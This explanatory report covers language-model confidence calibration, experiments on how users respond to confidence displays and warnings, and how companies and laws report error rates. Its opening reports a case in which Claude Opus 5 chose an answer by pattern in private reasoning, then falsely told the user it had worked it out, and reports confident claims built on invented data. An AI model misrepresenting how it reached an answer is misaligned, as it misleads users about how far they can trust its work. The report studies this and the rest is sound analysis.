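Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 includes a narrow test called "Overconfidence". A colleague gives Claude a faulty command for an unfamiliar program and asks for something similar. Claude should read the documentation before running a command that might change something, rather than guess the syntax. Opus 5 nearly always did so, scoring close to the maximum and higher than any earlier Claude model.

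The card also contains contrary evidence. Anthropic used AI models to summarise about 1.5 million episodes from the last phase of training. The clearest worrying pattern was that Opus 5 stated final answers more confidently than its reasoning could support, mostly in mathematics. In one episode, about a cube-folding puzzle, the model chose option B in its private reasoning because B is the typical answer to such puzzles. It then told the user it had reached B by checking which diagonals would meet, though it had never done so.

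People who tried Opus 5 before release reported that it made confident claims, sometimes based on invented data, and later withdrew them. Anthropic had another of its models, Claude Mythos 5, compare a draft of the card with internal records. In Mythos 5's assessment, the draft understated how often Opus 5 made and withdrew such claims. Anthropic revised the draft and plans to develop new measures of overconfidence.

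Anthropic reports "a surprising number of cases" of unsupported confidence but gives no rate, so readers can't compare Opus 5 with other models on this point. In the cube puzzle, the model's reasoning contained a usable warning about its confidence, but its answer to the user left the warning out. Training may encourage this omission if it rewards the right letter regardless of how the model arrived at it.

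### Calibrated on average, wrong for the user

A model can be well calibrated across all its answers but badly calibrated for users who ask about only one subject. Suppose an assistant answers 100 questions about films and 100 about law, always with 80% confidence, and gets 95 of the film questions and 65 of the law questions right. It is right on 80% of the 200 answers, so its expected calibration error (ECE) is zero. But the stated confidence implies a 20% error rate, while the actual rate is 35% for someone who asks only about law and 5% for someone who asks only about films.

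Real models show this pattern between hard and easy questions. In a preregistered study, *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models, all from 2025 or earlier, on six sets of questions. Confidence averaged 88% and accuracy 79%, but the gap varied between question sets. Nearly all the models were underconfident on school science and reading comprehension, and they were overconfident on logic problems from a law-school entrance test, where they got 59% right.

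To rule out other differences between subjects, the researchers built a test in which only the difficulty changes. A model is given a person's sex and current age, estimates their age at death, and states the probability that its estimate is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the actual age. Official life tables give the true probability. At the 1-year setting, the models' average confidence was 34%, while the true probability was 10%. As the task got easier, the models became underconfident. Models trained to reason were much better calibrated overall, with an average ECE of 4 points, compared with 15 for ordinary chat models.

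People show the same effect, and Michael and colleagues think the simplest explanation is statistical. If confidence responds only partly to difficulty, it will be too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones. This also helps explain why most models had calibration errors above 70% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of extremely hard academic questions, as OpenAI reported in 2025. Subtracting 9 points from every confidence figure would improve the average but worsen the underconfidence on easy questions.

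Differences between groups of users can be harder to spot, because one group may have the better ECE and another the better AUROC. In *Truth in Contrast*, Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026) tested ways of computing confidence from token probabilities, using the same true and false statements in eight languages. Their own method compares the probability the model assigns to a statement when told it is factual with the probability it assigns when told it isn't.

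| | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| English | 15.8 points | 0.78 |
| Spanish | 14.0 points | 0.73 |
| Thai | 6.4 points | 0.60 |
| Hindi | 6.0 points | 0.58 |

The method gives Hindi speakers the least help in telling true statements from false ones, but a developer who looked only at ECE would conclude that it serves them best. The Brier score for Hindi was 0.248, and assigning 50% confidence to every statement would score 0.25, so the confidence figures were probably well calibrated because they stayed near 50%.

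Checking calibration separately for each group takes a lot of data. A bin of 100 answers that are right 90% of the time has a margin of error of about 6 points. Ten such bins for each of AA-Omniscience's 42 topics would take 42,000 answers, but the current version of the test has only 3,000 questions. Dividing the answers by users' language as well would take many more. Developers can use fewer, wider bins, but one test of a few thousand questions isn't enough to establish that a model is calibrated for every kind of user.

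### Whether better calibration carries over to new tasks

The simplest way to correct a model's overconfidence is to measure it on one set of questions and adjust for it, but the same adjustment can be wrong for other questions. On Sánchez's document questions, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 83% of the time at an average confidence of about 98%, so a developer might decide to display 83% instead. When the model read values off charts in the same study, its average confidence was again 98%, but it was right 97% of the time. Displaying 83% for those answers would have replaced a well-calibrated figure with one that was 14 points too low.

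Such a correction also cannot improve discrimination if it keeps the answers in the same order, because AUROC depends only on the order. *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) tested a more flexible correction, learned on one set of questions and applied to another. ECE fell by about 14 points on average, so much of the calibration benefit carried over, but AUROC rose by an average of only a quarter of a point on a 100-point scale. When the researchers learned the correction on school science questions and applied it to PopQA, which asks about obscure people and things, AUROC fell by 6 points. They recommend learning the correction on the task at hand where possible.

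Developers can also train the model itself. *Scaling with Confidence* (2026) reports that rewarding accurate confidence improved both ECE and AUROC compared with rewarding right answers alone, and the method it introduces also did well on kinds of questions not included in training. This suggests that a model can learn something more general than a fixed discount. Another kind of calibration generalized less well. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) trained 12 models to choose at random with specified probabilities, as in simulating a biased coin. The models improved greatly on new examples of the same task, but only some of the gains extended to ordinary language, and several models got worse at arithmetic problems.

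Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, trained models to express uncertainty in words. They sampled ten answers to each training question, measured how far the answers agreed, and added a matching phrase, from "unlikely" to "certain". On their scale, 0.5 means the wording is unrelated to the agreement and 1 means a perfect match. Training on PopQA raised the score of OLMo2 13B, an open model, from 0.52 to 0.78. Almost all of the gain carried over to two other question sets, with scores of 0.76 and 0.77. Accuracy fell by at most 3.6 points.

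All three sets consist of short factual questions, so this is an easy test of transfer. The phrases also match how consistently the model gives the same answer, which isn't the same as how often it is right. A model trained this way would label a false answer "certain" if it gave that answer every time. DeepSeek Flash repeated four of its nine errors every time.

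## Experiments with users: what people do with error rates, warnings and stated confidence

A warning or a confidence figure is useful if it makes people less likely to follow wrong answers without making them ignore right ones. Most of the displays researchers have tested don't do this. They tend to change trust a little, can raise or lower reliance, and seldom make people's final decisions more accurate.

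### Trust, reliance and accuracy

Trust is an attitude, which researchers usually measure by asking people to rate a chatbot. Reliance is behaviour, such as submitting the chatbot's answer as one's own. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a study of how users scrutinise answers in real conversations, distinguishes the two because people can act on advice they distrust or check advice they trust. Accuracy is the share of people's final decisions that are right, and it can stay the same even when trust and reliance both change.

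More trust in a chatbot helps users when it is right and harms them when it is wrong. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people answered questions with the help of a chatbot that was sometimes wrong. Each additional point of trust was associated with about 31% lower odds of a correct final answer on the questions the chatbot got wrong, and with higher odds on those it got right. A study that reports only that a display "increased trust" therefore does not show whether users were better off.

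For the same reason, reliance on right answers and reliance on wrong ones need separate figures. Following a wrong answer is over-reliance, and rejecting a right one is under-reliance. Studies define these terms differently. *Should I Share this Translation?* (2025) counts over-reliance only when someone switches from a correct decision to an incorrect one. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) also counts a switch from one wrong option to another, so its rates will be higher for the same behaviour.

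### Telling people how accurate a model is

The best-known experiments on published accuracy predate today's chatbots. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, had 1,994 people predict whether participants in 40 speed dates would want to see their date again. After each prediction, people saw a model's prediction and could change their own. The researchers told some of them that the model was 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% accurate on earlier data and told others nothing about its accuracy. Everyone saw the same model predictions. After the first 20 dates, everyone learned that the model had got 80% of them right.

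The stated figure significantly affected how often people switched to the model's prediction and how much they said they trusted it. The effect shrank once they had seen the model's results. In a follow-up, the stated figure still affected people who had seen the model get everything right, but it had at most a very small effect on those who had seen it get only 55% right.

Users are sensible to give weight to their own experience, since a model may do worse in practice than in the developer's tests. But a score of 80% on only 20 items has a margin of error of about 18 points, and a user who checks 20 answers from a chatbot with a 2% error rate has a 67% chance of finding no errors. Users of today's chatbots also get no feedback screen. For rare errors, a published rate from a large, relevant test is better evidence than most people can collect.

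Later experiments with other kinds of AI found that an accuracy figure doesn't always have much effect. In *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (2020), people judged whether reviews were genuine, and telling them the model's accuracy didn't significantly raise their trust in it. He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023), in *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*, used familiar analogies to explain the figure. People understood it better, but they didn't necessarily rely on the system more appropriately or make better decisions with it. Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, showed people both the model's overall accuracy and its confidence in single predictions. Overall accuracy, whether stated or observed, generally had more influence on whether people followed the model.

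*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) describes a small experiment showing that people can underuse an AI even when they know how often it has been right. Participants answered hard questions alone, then saw the AI's answer, then its explanation. The researchers told them that the AI had been right about 76% of the time.

| | Participants' accuracy |
|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% |
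| After seeing the AI's answer | 49.8% |
| After seeing its explanation as well | 48.8% |

If the AI was as accurate on these questions as on earlier ones, participants would have gained about another 26 points by copying all its answers. The explanations made them more confident but no more accurate. The test statistics imply a sample of only about 27 people, so the figures are rough, but the shortfall is large.

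These participants evidently rejected many correct answers. A confidence figure for each answer is meant to help people choose which answers to reject, something an average can't do.

### Showing confidence as a number or label

In the largest recent experiment, *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed each of 5,151 American AI users a screenshot of one chatbot conversation. The question was about caring for a snake plant, a physics calculation or the dose of a blood-pressure drug, and the answer was either right or wrong. One group saw only the answer. The others also saw a confidence label, a percentage (85% or 30%), a more prominent confidence bubble, icons for sources, or sources with confident or doubtful wording.

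On a five-point scale of accuracy, people rated answers 3.77 on average when they saw a high-confidence display and 3.62 when they saw a low-confidence one. The average ratings of right and wrong answers also differed by 0.15 points, even though one wrong answer gave a starting dose five times too high. People could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones, and a low-confidence display did little to make them more cautious.

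Trust was lowest with percentages, significantly lower than with plain labels or source icons. After the researchers revealed whether the answer was right, the type of display no longer significantly affected trust. Trust rose by 0.45 points on average if the answer was right and fell by 1.42 points if it was wrong. People who had seen a high-confidence display lost more trust overall, which Warren and colleagues take as a reason to make confidence displays conservative. Conservative displays could help a chatbot's reputation, but overly cautious ones will lead some people to discard good answers.

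This experiment measured only attitudes. Participants did not have to act on the answer and could not check it. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) measured decisions in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*. They gave 192 people eight hard yes-or-no medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants could follow links or search the web before deciding. A quarter of them saw no confidence information. The rest saw either an uncertainty score for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each reasoning step, or red highlighting on the most uncertain words.

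| | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No confidence information | 83% | 52% | 66% |
| Score for the whole answer | 77% | 55% | 62% |
| Score for each reasoning step | 82% | 52% | 65% |
| Highlighted words | 89% | 57% | 65% |

None of the displays significantly changed accuracy. Highlighting individual words raised overall agreement with the model from 67% to 73%, and agreement rose for both right and wrong answers. Perhaps people took the many unhighlighted words to be ones the model had marked as reliable. Accuracy was lowest when people saw the score for the whole answer, the display most like a simple percentage, although the difference could be due to chance.

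Confidence displays may still work despite these results. The researchers deliberately used the model's confidence figures without selecting for quality, and noted that such figures are often too high even for wrong answers. A display can't help people tell right answers from wrong ones if the figures don't differ between them. An experiment might turn out better with a model whose confidence separates the two well, as Claude Sonnet 5's did on trivia.

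Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020), found that confidence scores helped people trust a model more when it was more likely to be right, but didn't make their final decisions more accurate. Knowing that a model is unsure helps people only if they can do better themselves, through their own knowledge or by checking.

A confidence figure can also make people more confident in their own decisions. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people rated that confidence at about 5.9 out of 7 when the AI displayed high certainty and 5.6 when it displayed low certainty. Whether the AI's advice was correct made a smaller difference, about 0.1 points. Users will therefore probably be too confident when the AI displays high certainty in wrong advice.

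Part of the difficulty is that people disagree about what the number means. In interviews with eight AI users, Warren and colleagues heard several interpretations:

- the chance that the answer is right
- the share of the answer that is right
- how closely the answer follows its source
- a sign that the system has already checked the answer

Some people switched between these interpretations during one interview. Someone who reads "85%" as the chance of being right should expect about one such answer in seven to be wrong, while someone who thinks it means the answer has already passed a check has no reason to look further. Most interviewees still preferred percentages to labels because percentages seemed more exact, even though participants in the experiment trusted them least.

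### Expressing doubt in words

There is better evidence for hedged wording than for percentages. In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer yes-or-no medical questions, most with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but...", participants agreed with it less often and got more questions right than when it expressed no doubt. An exploratory analysis attributed the gain to less reliance on wrong answers, though some over-reliance remained. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but..." had similar but weaker effects that weren't statistically significant.

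The researchers had added the phrases expressing doubt at random, to right and wrong answers alike. The phrases therefore gave no information about which answers were wrong, and they must have helped by making people more careful in general. This is encouraging, because it means hedging can help even if a model is badly calibrated. But general caution helps only when errors are common enough. If nearly all the answers had been right, the same phrases would mostly have led people to doubt correct answers.

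Small changes in wording can have large effects. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports how often people chose to rely on an answer that began with a given phrase:

| Phrase | Chose to rely on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "While there is some uncertainty, I would guess" | 16% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty confident it's" | 84% |
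| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

Every figure is a multiple of 4%, which is consistent with 25 responses per phrase, so the 16-point gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" could come from four people. The difference between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be chance. A developer who wants a phrase to convey a 70% chance of being right would have to test it on users, because "pretty sure" and "pretty confident" look interchangeable but had very different effects.

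The effect of phrasing may also vary by language. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) used a similar design with 45 bilingual people for each language studied. Each participant saw 30 questions in English and 30 in the other language, each with only the start of the model's response, and chose whether to rely on it or look up the answer. Showing only the opening phrase isolates the effect of the wording, but also makes the wording matter more than it would in a full answer with reasons and details.

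Most chatbot answers contain few hedges, so users have to judge them by other features. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2024) compared people's estimates of how likely a model's answers were to be right with the model's own computed confidence. People's estimates had a much higher calibration error, and on multiple-choice questions they mostly overestimated the models' accuracy. The models' computed confidence contained usable information about which answers were doubtful, but their standard explanations left it out.

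Longer explanations made the problem worse by raising people's confidence in an answer even when the extra length did not make it more accurate. When the researchers changed the explanations to express the model's actual confidence, people estimated its accuracy more closely and got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This is probably the best evidence that communicating confidence can work. However, the participants only estimated accuracy and made no decisions of their own, and the models date from 2023.

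### General warnings

A warning that a chatbot can make mistakes is the same for every answer, so it can't help anyone decide which answers to doubt. It might still make people read more carefully. Bo and colleagues tested this with 400 people, who answered two difficult logic questions from a law-school entrance test and estimated the number of beans in two jars. They first answered each question alone, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The researchers made sure much of the advice was wrong.

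Some participants saw a reminder to verify the information. Others saw the model's uncertain words highlighted in red, or advice that argued for an answer without stating it. The table covers the logic questions on which participants had initially disagreed with the advice.

| | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66% | 56% |
| Reminder to verify | 71% | 44% |
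| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% |
| Answer implied but not stated | 58% | 37% |

The reminder looks like the best option, because people followed wrong advice less often without ignoring more of the right advice. The highlighting and the implied answers also reduced over-reliance, but people seemed to follow less of the right advice, though those drops weren't statistically significant. Highlighting also lowered people's ratings of how accurate and helpful the advice was.

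The evidence for the reminder is fairly weak. The researchers compared how often people followed right and wrong advice, and the reminder significantly improved that ratio on one of the two tasks (p = 0.04), but not on the bean-counting task. The improvement was the only significant result among 12 such comparisons across both tasks, and one such result could easily occur by chance.

A prominent warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes had no detectable effect in a trial with medical students. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, gave 186 students three ambiguous cases, each with two possible diagnoses. After a student chose one, "ChatGPT" argued for the other. Half of the students saw the warning. Students changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time with the warning and 15.3% without it.

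The word "fail" in the title is too strong. The 95% interval for the odds of changing a diagnosis runs from 0.46 to 2.59 times the odds without a warning, so the trial can't rule out a large effect in either direction. The students also followed the advice so rarely that there was little over-reliance for a warning to reduce. Because the cases were deliberately ambiguous, the trial can't show whether the students who changed their minds were wrong to do so. The warning may matter more to people who already trust the chatbot.

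### Links to sources

Unlike a warning or a percentage, a link lets people check whether the answer is right, but it can also reassure people who never open it. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), participants asked a website their own questions and received answers with zero, one or five citations. Citations significantly raised trust, even when the researchers had picked them at random from answers to other people's questions. Participants who checked the citations trusted the answers less. Checking may have exposed the irrelevant citations, or people who were already suspicious may have been more likely to check.

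Sources do better in experiments that measure reliance. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), an experiment with 308 people, found that explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, while sources reduced reliance on wrong ones. According to Warren and colleagues' summary, people who checked the sources were better at deciding when to rely on the answer, though some over-reliance remained. Of all the displays tested on chatbots, links are perhaps the most likely to reduce over-reliance for the right reason, because they let people discover the error.

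Citations can also reduce needless distrust. In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026), people judged a chatbot's statements about a dataset, and citations to the underlying analysis made the statements seem more accurate. Every statement was correct, so the increase in belief was an improvement. It would have been harmful if the statements had been false, as the random citations show.

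Confidence displays may discourage people from using links. In the experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues, participants clicked a link on 56% of questions when they saw no confidence information, but on only 32% when they saw a diagram with a score for each reasoning step. Web searches fell from 34% to 25%. Participants apparently treated the diagram as a substitute for checking. Accuracy hardly changed, which suggests that many of the skipped checks wouldn't have helped with such hard questions. On questions that a quick search could settle, skipping the search might reduce accuracy much more.

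Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 American AI users in 2025. Of these, 947 said they sometimes verified answers, 14 said they always did, and 39 said they never did. They usually searched online or looked at the chatbot's sources. Asking the chatbot how confident it was was among the least common methods. People probably overstate how often they check, and one interviewee admitted to skipping it when in a rush. Still, the answers suggest that better links to sources would fit people's habits more easily than confidence figures would.

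### Paid participants and ordinary users

The most important difference between these experiments and ordinary use may be how often the AI is wrong. Villavicencio and colleagues made half of the answers wrong, and Bo and colleagues gave right and wrong advice equally often on the logic questions. Such high error rates make over-reliance easy to measure, but they also make caution look more valuable than it would be with a more accurate chatbot.

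The table shows what would happen if 90% of the advice were right and people followed right and wrong advice as often as they did in the experiments. For the logic questions, a good decision means following right advice or rejecting wrong advice after an initial disagreement. For the medical questions, it means a correct final answer.

| | Good decisions, half the advice right | Good decisions, 90% of the advice right |
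|---|---|---|
| Logic questions, plain advice | 55% | 64% |
| Logic questions, highlighted words | 57% | 53% |
| Medical questions, no confidence information | 66% | 79% |
| Medical questions, score for the whole answer | 61% | 73% |
| Medical questions, highlighted words | 66% | 84% |

On the logic questions, highlighting made people 18 points less likely to follow wrong advice and 14 points less likely to follow right advice. That is a small net gain when right and wrong advice are equally common, but a large loss when right advice is nine times as common. On the medical questions, where highlighting made people agree more, it doesn't help in the first case but does in the second. People would probably adapt to a more accurate chatbot, so these calculations aren't forecasts. But they show that an experiment in which half the answers are wrong can lead designers to choose the wrong display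 for a chatbot that is usually right.

Participants also have less to lose than most users with a serious question. Bo and colleagues paid participants $1.28 plus a bonus of up to 26 cents for correct answers, and the average bonus was 7 cents. Yin and colleagues found that paying 10 cents for each correct prediction made no significant difference, but they accept that very high stakes might. In the survey, 39% of people said high stakes prompted them to check, so warnings about medical or legal answers might work better on patients and clients than on people answering a quiz.

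Other features of the experiments probably make participants more careful than usual. They know that someone is studying them. Bo and colleagues had them work out an answer before seeing the advice, which encourages independent thought, whereas many real users go straight to the chatbot. Villavicencio and colleagues placed links and a search panel next to each question and recruited only people with degrees. Their participants often clicked links, while Warren and colleagues cite the earlier experiment by Kim, Liao and colleagues as evidence that people often don't. The rate of checking in any one experiment is therefore a poor estimate of how often people check at home.

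Most of the experiments also last only a few minutes. Bo and colleagues suspect that people would learn to ignore a warning that appears under every answer, as hospital staff learn to ignore frequent false alarms. If so, short experiments overstate the benefit of a permanent warning. Confidence figures could become more or less useful over time. People can learn how often answers marked 60% are wrong, but only by checking some of them.

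Records of real conversations avoid many of these problems, since users are unpaid and ask their own questions. However, as *Signals, Evidence, and Context* points out, they show what people type next but not most of what they believe or later decide. A user who stops writing may have accepted the answer, looked it up elsewhere or given up. To measure all three outcomes in ordinary use, a company would have to randomly vary the display in a working chatbot, grade the answers, and ask a sample of users what they did with them.

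## What users are told now, and proposals for better reporting

The warning that chatbot users see beside an answer usually contains no error rate. Claude's is "Claude can make mistakes. Please double-check responses", as quoted in ToolNavs' *Claude's three most common prompts*. In 2023 every page of ChatGPT warned that it "may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts", a warning that the programmer and blogger Simon Willison quotes and calls clearly inadequate (Willison, 2023). The later wording, "ChatGPT can make mistakes", which the trial with medical students tested, is shorter and covers every kind of error. A user cannot tell from either version whether to expect one wrong answer in 200 or one in three.

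The terms of use can be much harsher. Microsoft's terms for Copilot, last updated in October 2025, describe it as "for entertainment purposes only", according to TechBriefly's *Microsoft faces backlash over Copilot warning in its own terms* (2026). TechSpot reports that they also tell people to use it at their own risk. After criticism in April 2026, Microsoft called this "legacy language" and promised to change it. The phrase never described the product realistically, since Microsoft sells Copilot to companies for office work. It seems to have been meant to protect Microsoft, and it didn't help users decide which answers to check.

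Anthropic's help page, *Claude is providing incorrect or misleading responses. What's going on?*, is more useful because it describes particular kinds of error. Claude may get confused about current events, and it may produce quotations that look authoritative but have no basis in fact. A user who reads this can check every quotation. But people who open a page with this title have probably already noticed a mistake.

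EMARKETER's *Chatbots scale back their medical advice warnings* describes a study of models from OpenAI, Google and about a dozen other developers, using 500 health questions and 1,500 medical images. The models now less often include a disclaimer that they aren't qualified to give medical advice. The researchers didn't count advice to see a doctor as a disclaimer, so the decline doesn't show that chatbots have stopped giving that advice.

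### Where to look for an error rate

A user who wants a model's error rate has to look in a system card or a launch post. In May 2025, OpenAI tried to make this easier with its *Safety evaluations hub*, a page for comparing its models' test results. System cards give results only at launch, but OpenAI promised to update the hub periodically. For hallucinations, the hub gave each model's accuracy and hallucination rate on SimpleQA and on PersonQA, a set of questions about people, both without web search. Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content* objected that OpenAI runs the tests and chooses which results to share, so nobody can be sure it will disclose every problem.

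OpenAI changed the hub at least once after launch. A later summary by xinli95, in *OpenAI Safety Evaluations Hub*, lists SimpleQA Verified and a set of "Production Benchmarks", which were not in the launch version. It is unclear whether OpenAI still updates the hub. ConductAtlas compared versions of the company's main safety page and found that by August 2026 the page was directing readers to a "deployment safety hub" instead.

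That newer page, OpenAI's *Deployment safety*, is mainly a list of documents. Recent entries include an October 2026 update on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, another on Luna dated 29 October, and an addendum to the Astra card about GPT-6.1 Terra. A user looking for an error rate has to know which model wrote the answer, open the right document, and check whether it contains a test of factual accuracy.

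When OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model in October 2025, it published the new SimpleQA results in *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, a document about sensitive conversations. Few people wondering whether ChatGPT had become less reliable would have looked there. The hallucination rate had risen from 49% to 52% since August, and accuracy had fallen from 46% to 44%. SimpleQA has more than 4,000 questions, so a three-point rise is probably not due to chance. The questions are deliberately hard, but the addendum gives the rate with little explanation, so readers could easily have concluded that half of ChatGPT's answers were false.

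Launch posts are easier to find, but their figures can change within hours, as Astra's did, and some give only a percentage reduction from an earlier model.

### What European law will require

The European Union's AI Act will require the instructions for a high-risk system to state its levels of accuracy and the metrics used, according to *Article 15* on the European Commission's site. *Article 13*, on the same site, requires the provider to give the level of accuracy that it has tested and that users can expect, along with any known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect it. When appropriate, the provider must also report how well the system performs for the groups of people on whom it will be used. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 74* reproduces a passage from the Act's preamble that urges providers to present all this clearly, without misleading statements.

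These duties cover two groups of systems. SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the main examples:

| | Examples | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses (Annex III) | Employment, education, critical infrastructure, biometrics, border control | 2 December 2027 |
| Regulated products (Annex I) | AI built into lifts or toys | 2 August 2028 |

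The dates come from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed the duties, partly because the technical standards were late. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. A system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt unless its design later changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes.

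Most people who use chatbots will get nothing from these articles. Software sold for screening job applicants is high-risk, but a general chatbot doesn't become high-risk just because someone asks it about employment law. Even when a system is covered, the instructions are for its "deployer", a term whose legal definition, quoted in Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on deployers*, excludes anyone using AI for a personal, non-professional activity. An employer will therefore receive the accuracy figures for its screening software, but the Act doesn't require anyone to give them to the applicants. The broader transparency duties in Article 50 have applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations*. They require telling people that they are dealing with AI or with material it has made, but not how often it is wrong.

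The Act also leaves the choice of metric to the provider. It doesn't clearly define accuracy, as appliedAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* points out, and it only calls on the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and methods. If gpt-5-thinking-mini were a high-risk system, its provider could correctly declare an accuracy of 22% on SimpleQA by counting all questions, or 46% by leaving out abstentions. The provider would have to state the metric, so a careful buyer should at least be able to see which one it chose.

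### Two American cases

American authorities have used general laws against deceptive advertising. In September 2024 Texas settled with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software summarises patients' conditions and treatment for hospital staff. At least four major hospitals in the state were giving the company patient data in real time, according to a 2024 press release from the Texas Attorney General.

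Pieces had advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 per 100,000, which is the same limit. Neither rate is informative unless readers know whether it is per summary, per claim or per some other unit. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that Pieces had produced more than 5.4 million summaries. For 5.4 million summaries, a severe rate measured per summary would mean fewer than 54 severe errors. If the rate was per claim, and each summary made 20 claims, there could have been almost 1,080.

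A rate that low is also hard to demonstrate. By the rule of three, someone would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors to show with 95% confidence that the rate was below 1 per 100,000.

The attorney general called the figures "likely inaccurate". Law360's *Takeaways From Texas AG's Novel AI Health Settlement* (2024) reports that Pieces denied any wrongdoing and the state imposed no fine. The settlement therefore didn't establish the true rate. WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General's Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024) describes the settlement's main terms. For five years, whenever Pieces advertises a metric for its generative AI, it must explain clearly and conspicuously what the metric means and how it calculated the result, unless an independent auditor's findings support the claim. Pieces must also warn customers about known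 limitations and potentially harmful uses.

Pieces replied that it had based its rate on its own severity scale, and that the industry had no common scale for hallucinations in hospital summaries (The HIPAA Journal, *Texas Attorney General Resolves Investigation of GenAI Healthcare Technology Firm*). The lack of a common scale makes it harder for companies to report serious errors separately. But it also makes it more important that they explain the scale they use, because a hospital can't interpret "severe" without seeing it.

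In the other case, Workado advertised that its program for detecting AI-written text was over 98% accurate on all types of text. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, alleged that the company lacked evidence for this. According to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025), the model behind the detector had been trained to classify academic writing, but customers submitted marketing text. In testing, the model correctly classified non-academic AI-written text only about 53% of the time, barely better than chance.

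The FTC approved the final order on 28 August 2025, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues*. Workado may make claims about how well its detectors work only if the claims are not misleading and it has "competent and reliable evidence" for them when it makes them. It must keep that evidence, email eligible customers about the settlement, and report on its compliance, the FTC announced. The proposed order, which had a 20-year term, also required Workado to post a description of its evidence within a day of making a claim. According to Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025), what counts as competent evidence for an AI system is still unsettled, but it will probably include information about training and testing.

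Chatbot companies could easily make the same mistake Workado made with its detector. For example, a company might measure a 4% error rate on article summaries and advertise it as the rate for medical questions, which it hadn't tested.

Pieces must tell customers about known limitations regardless of what it advertises, but neither settlement requires a company that makes no accuracy claims to publish an error rate. Companies therefore have a reason to prefer a vague warning to an accurate error rate, since a warning that a chatbot "can make mistakes" needs no supporting evidence. Stricter enforcement could make published rates more trustworthy but also rarer, unless the law requires companies to publish them.

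### One rate, a table, a confidence figure or a warning

Companies tend to favour one headline rate in launches and advertising. A single rate is easy to remember and compare, and the speed-dating experiments show that people pay attention to a stated accuracy. Google DeepMind also makes a reasonable case for a combined score, since people often don't know which abilities they will need.

Readers apply a headline rate to everything. thefuturai's *Things to consider when using Claude AI* gives Claude 3 Sonnet a hallucination rate of 6% and tells readers to expect a mistake 6% of the time. No single test can support that prediction, because the same model can have an error rate below 5% on one task and above 90% on another. A single rate makes more sense for a product with only one task. For Pieces, an error rate per summary would have been sensible to publish, with a definition and enough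 evidence.

A table of rates by task avoids this misreading. Google already publishes the four FACTS scores separately, and Article 13's requirement to describe what affects accuracy also supports reporting by task. OpenAI argues that reporting accuracy alone creates a "false dichotomy between right and wrong", and Şenol insists on reading accuracy together with coverage. The table should therefore have separate columns for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

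Measuring an error rate of about 5% to within one percentage point takes roughly 1,800 independent questions, so a good table covering ten tasks would need about 18,000. Developers also update their models often, and each update could change every row. Outside testers usually have far less data. *Can you trust AI*, an investigation by the British consumer organisation Which?, put 40 common questions to six AI tools, covering money, law, health and diet, and consumer rights and travel. That is about ten questions per area if they were evenly divided, so one bad answer could move a tool's score in an area by ten points. But people do ask these questions, so an ordinary reader can use the results more easily than a score on SimpleQA.

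A company might also choose rows on which its model does well, and a user may not know which row applies. For example, a question about whether an employer can deduct the cost of a broken laptop from someone's wages is about both law and money.

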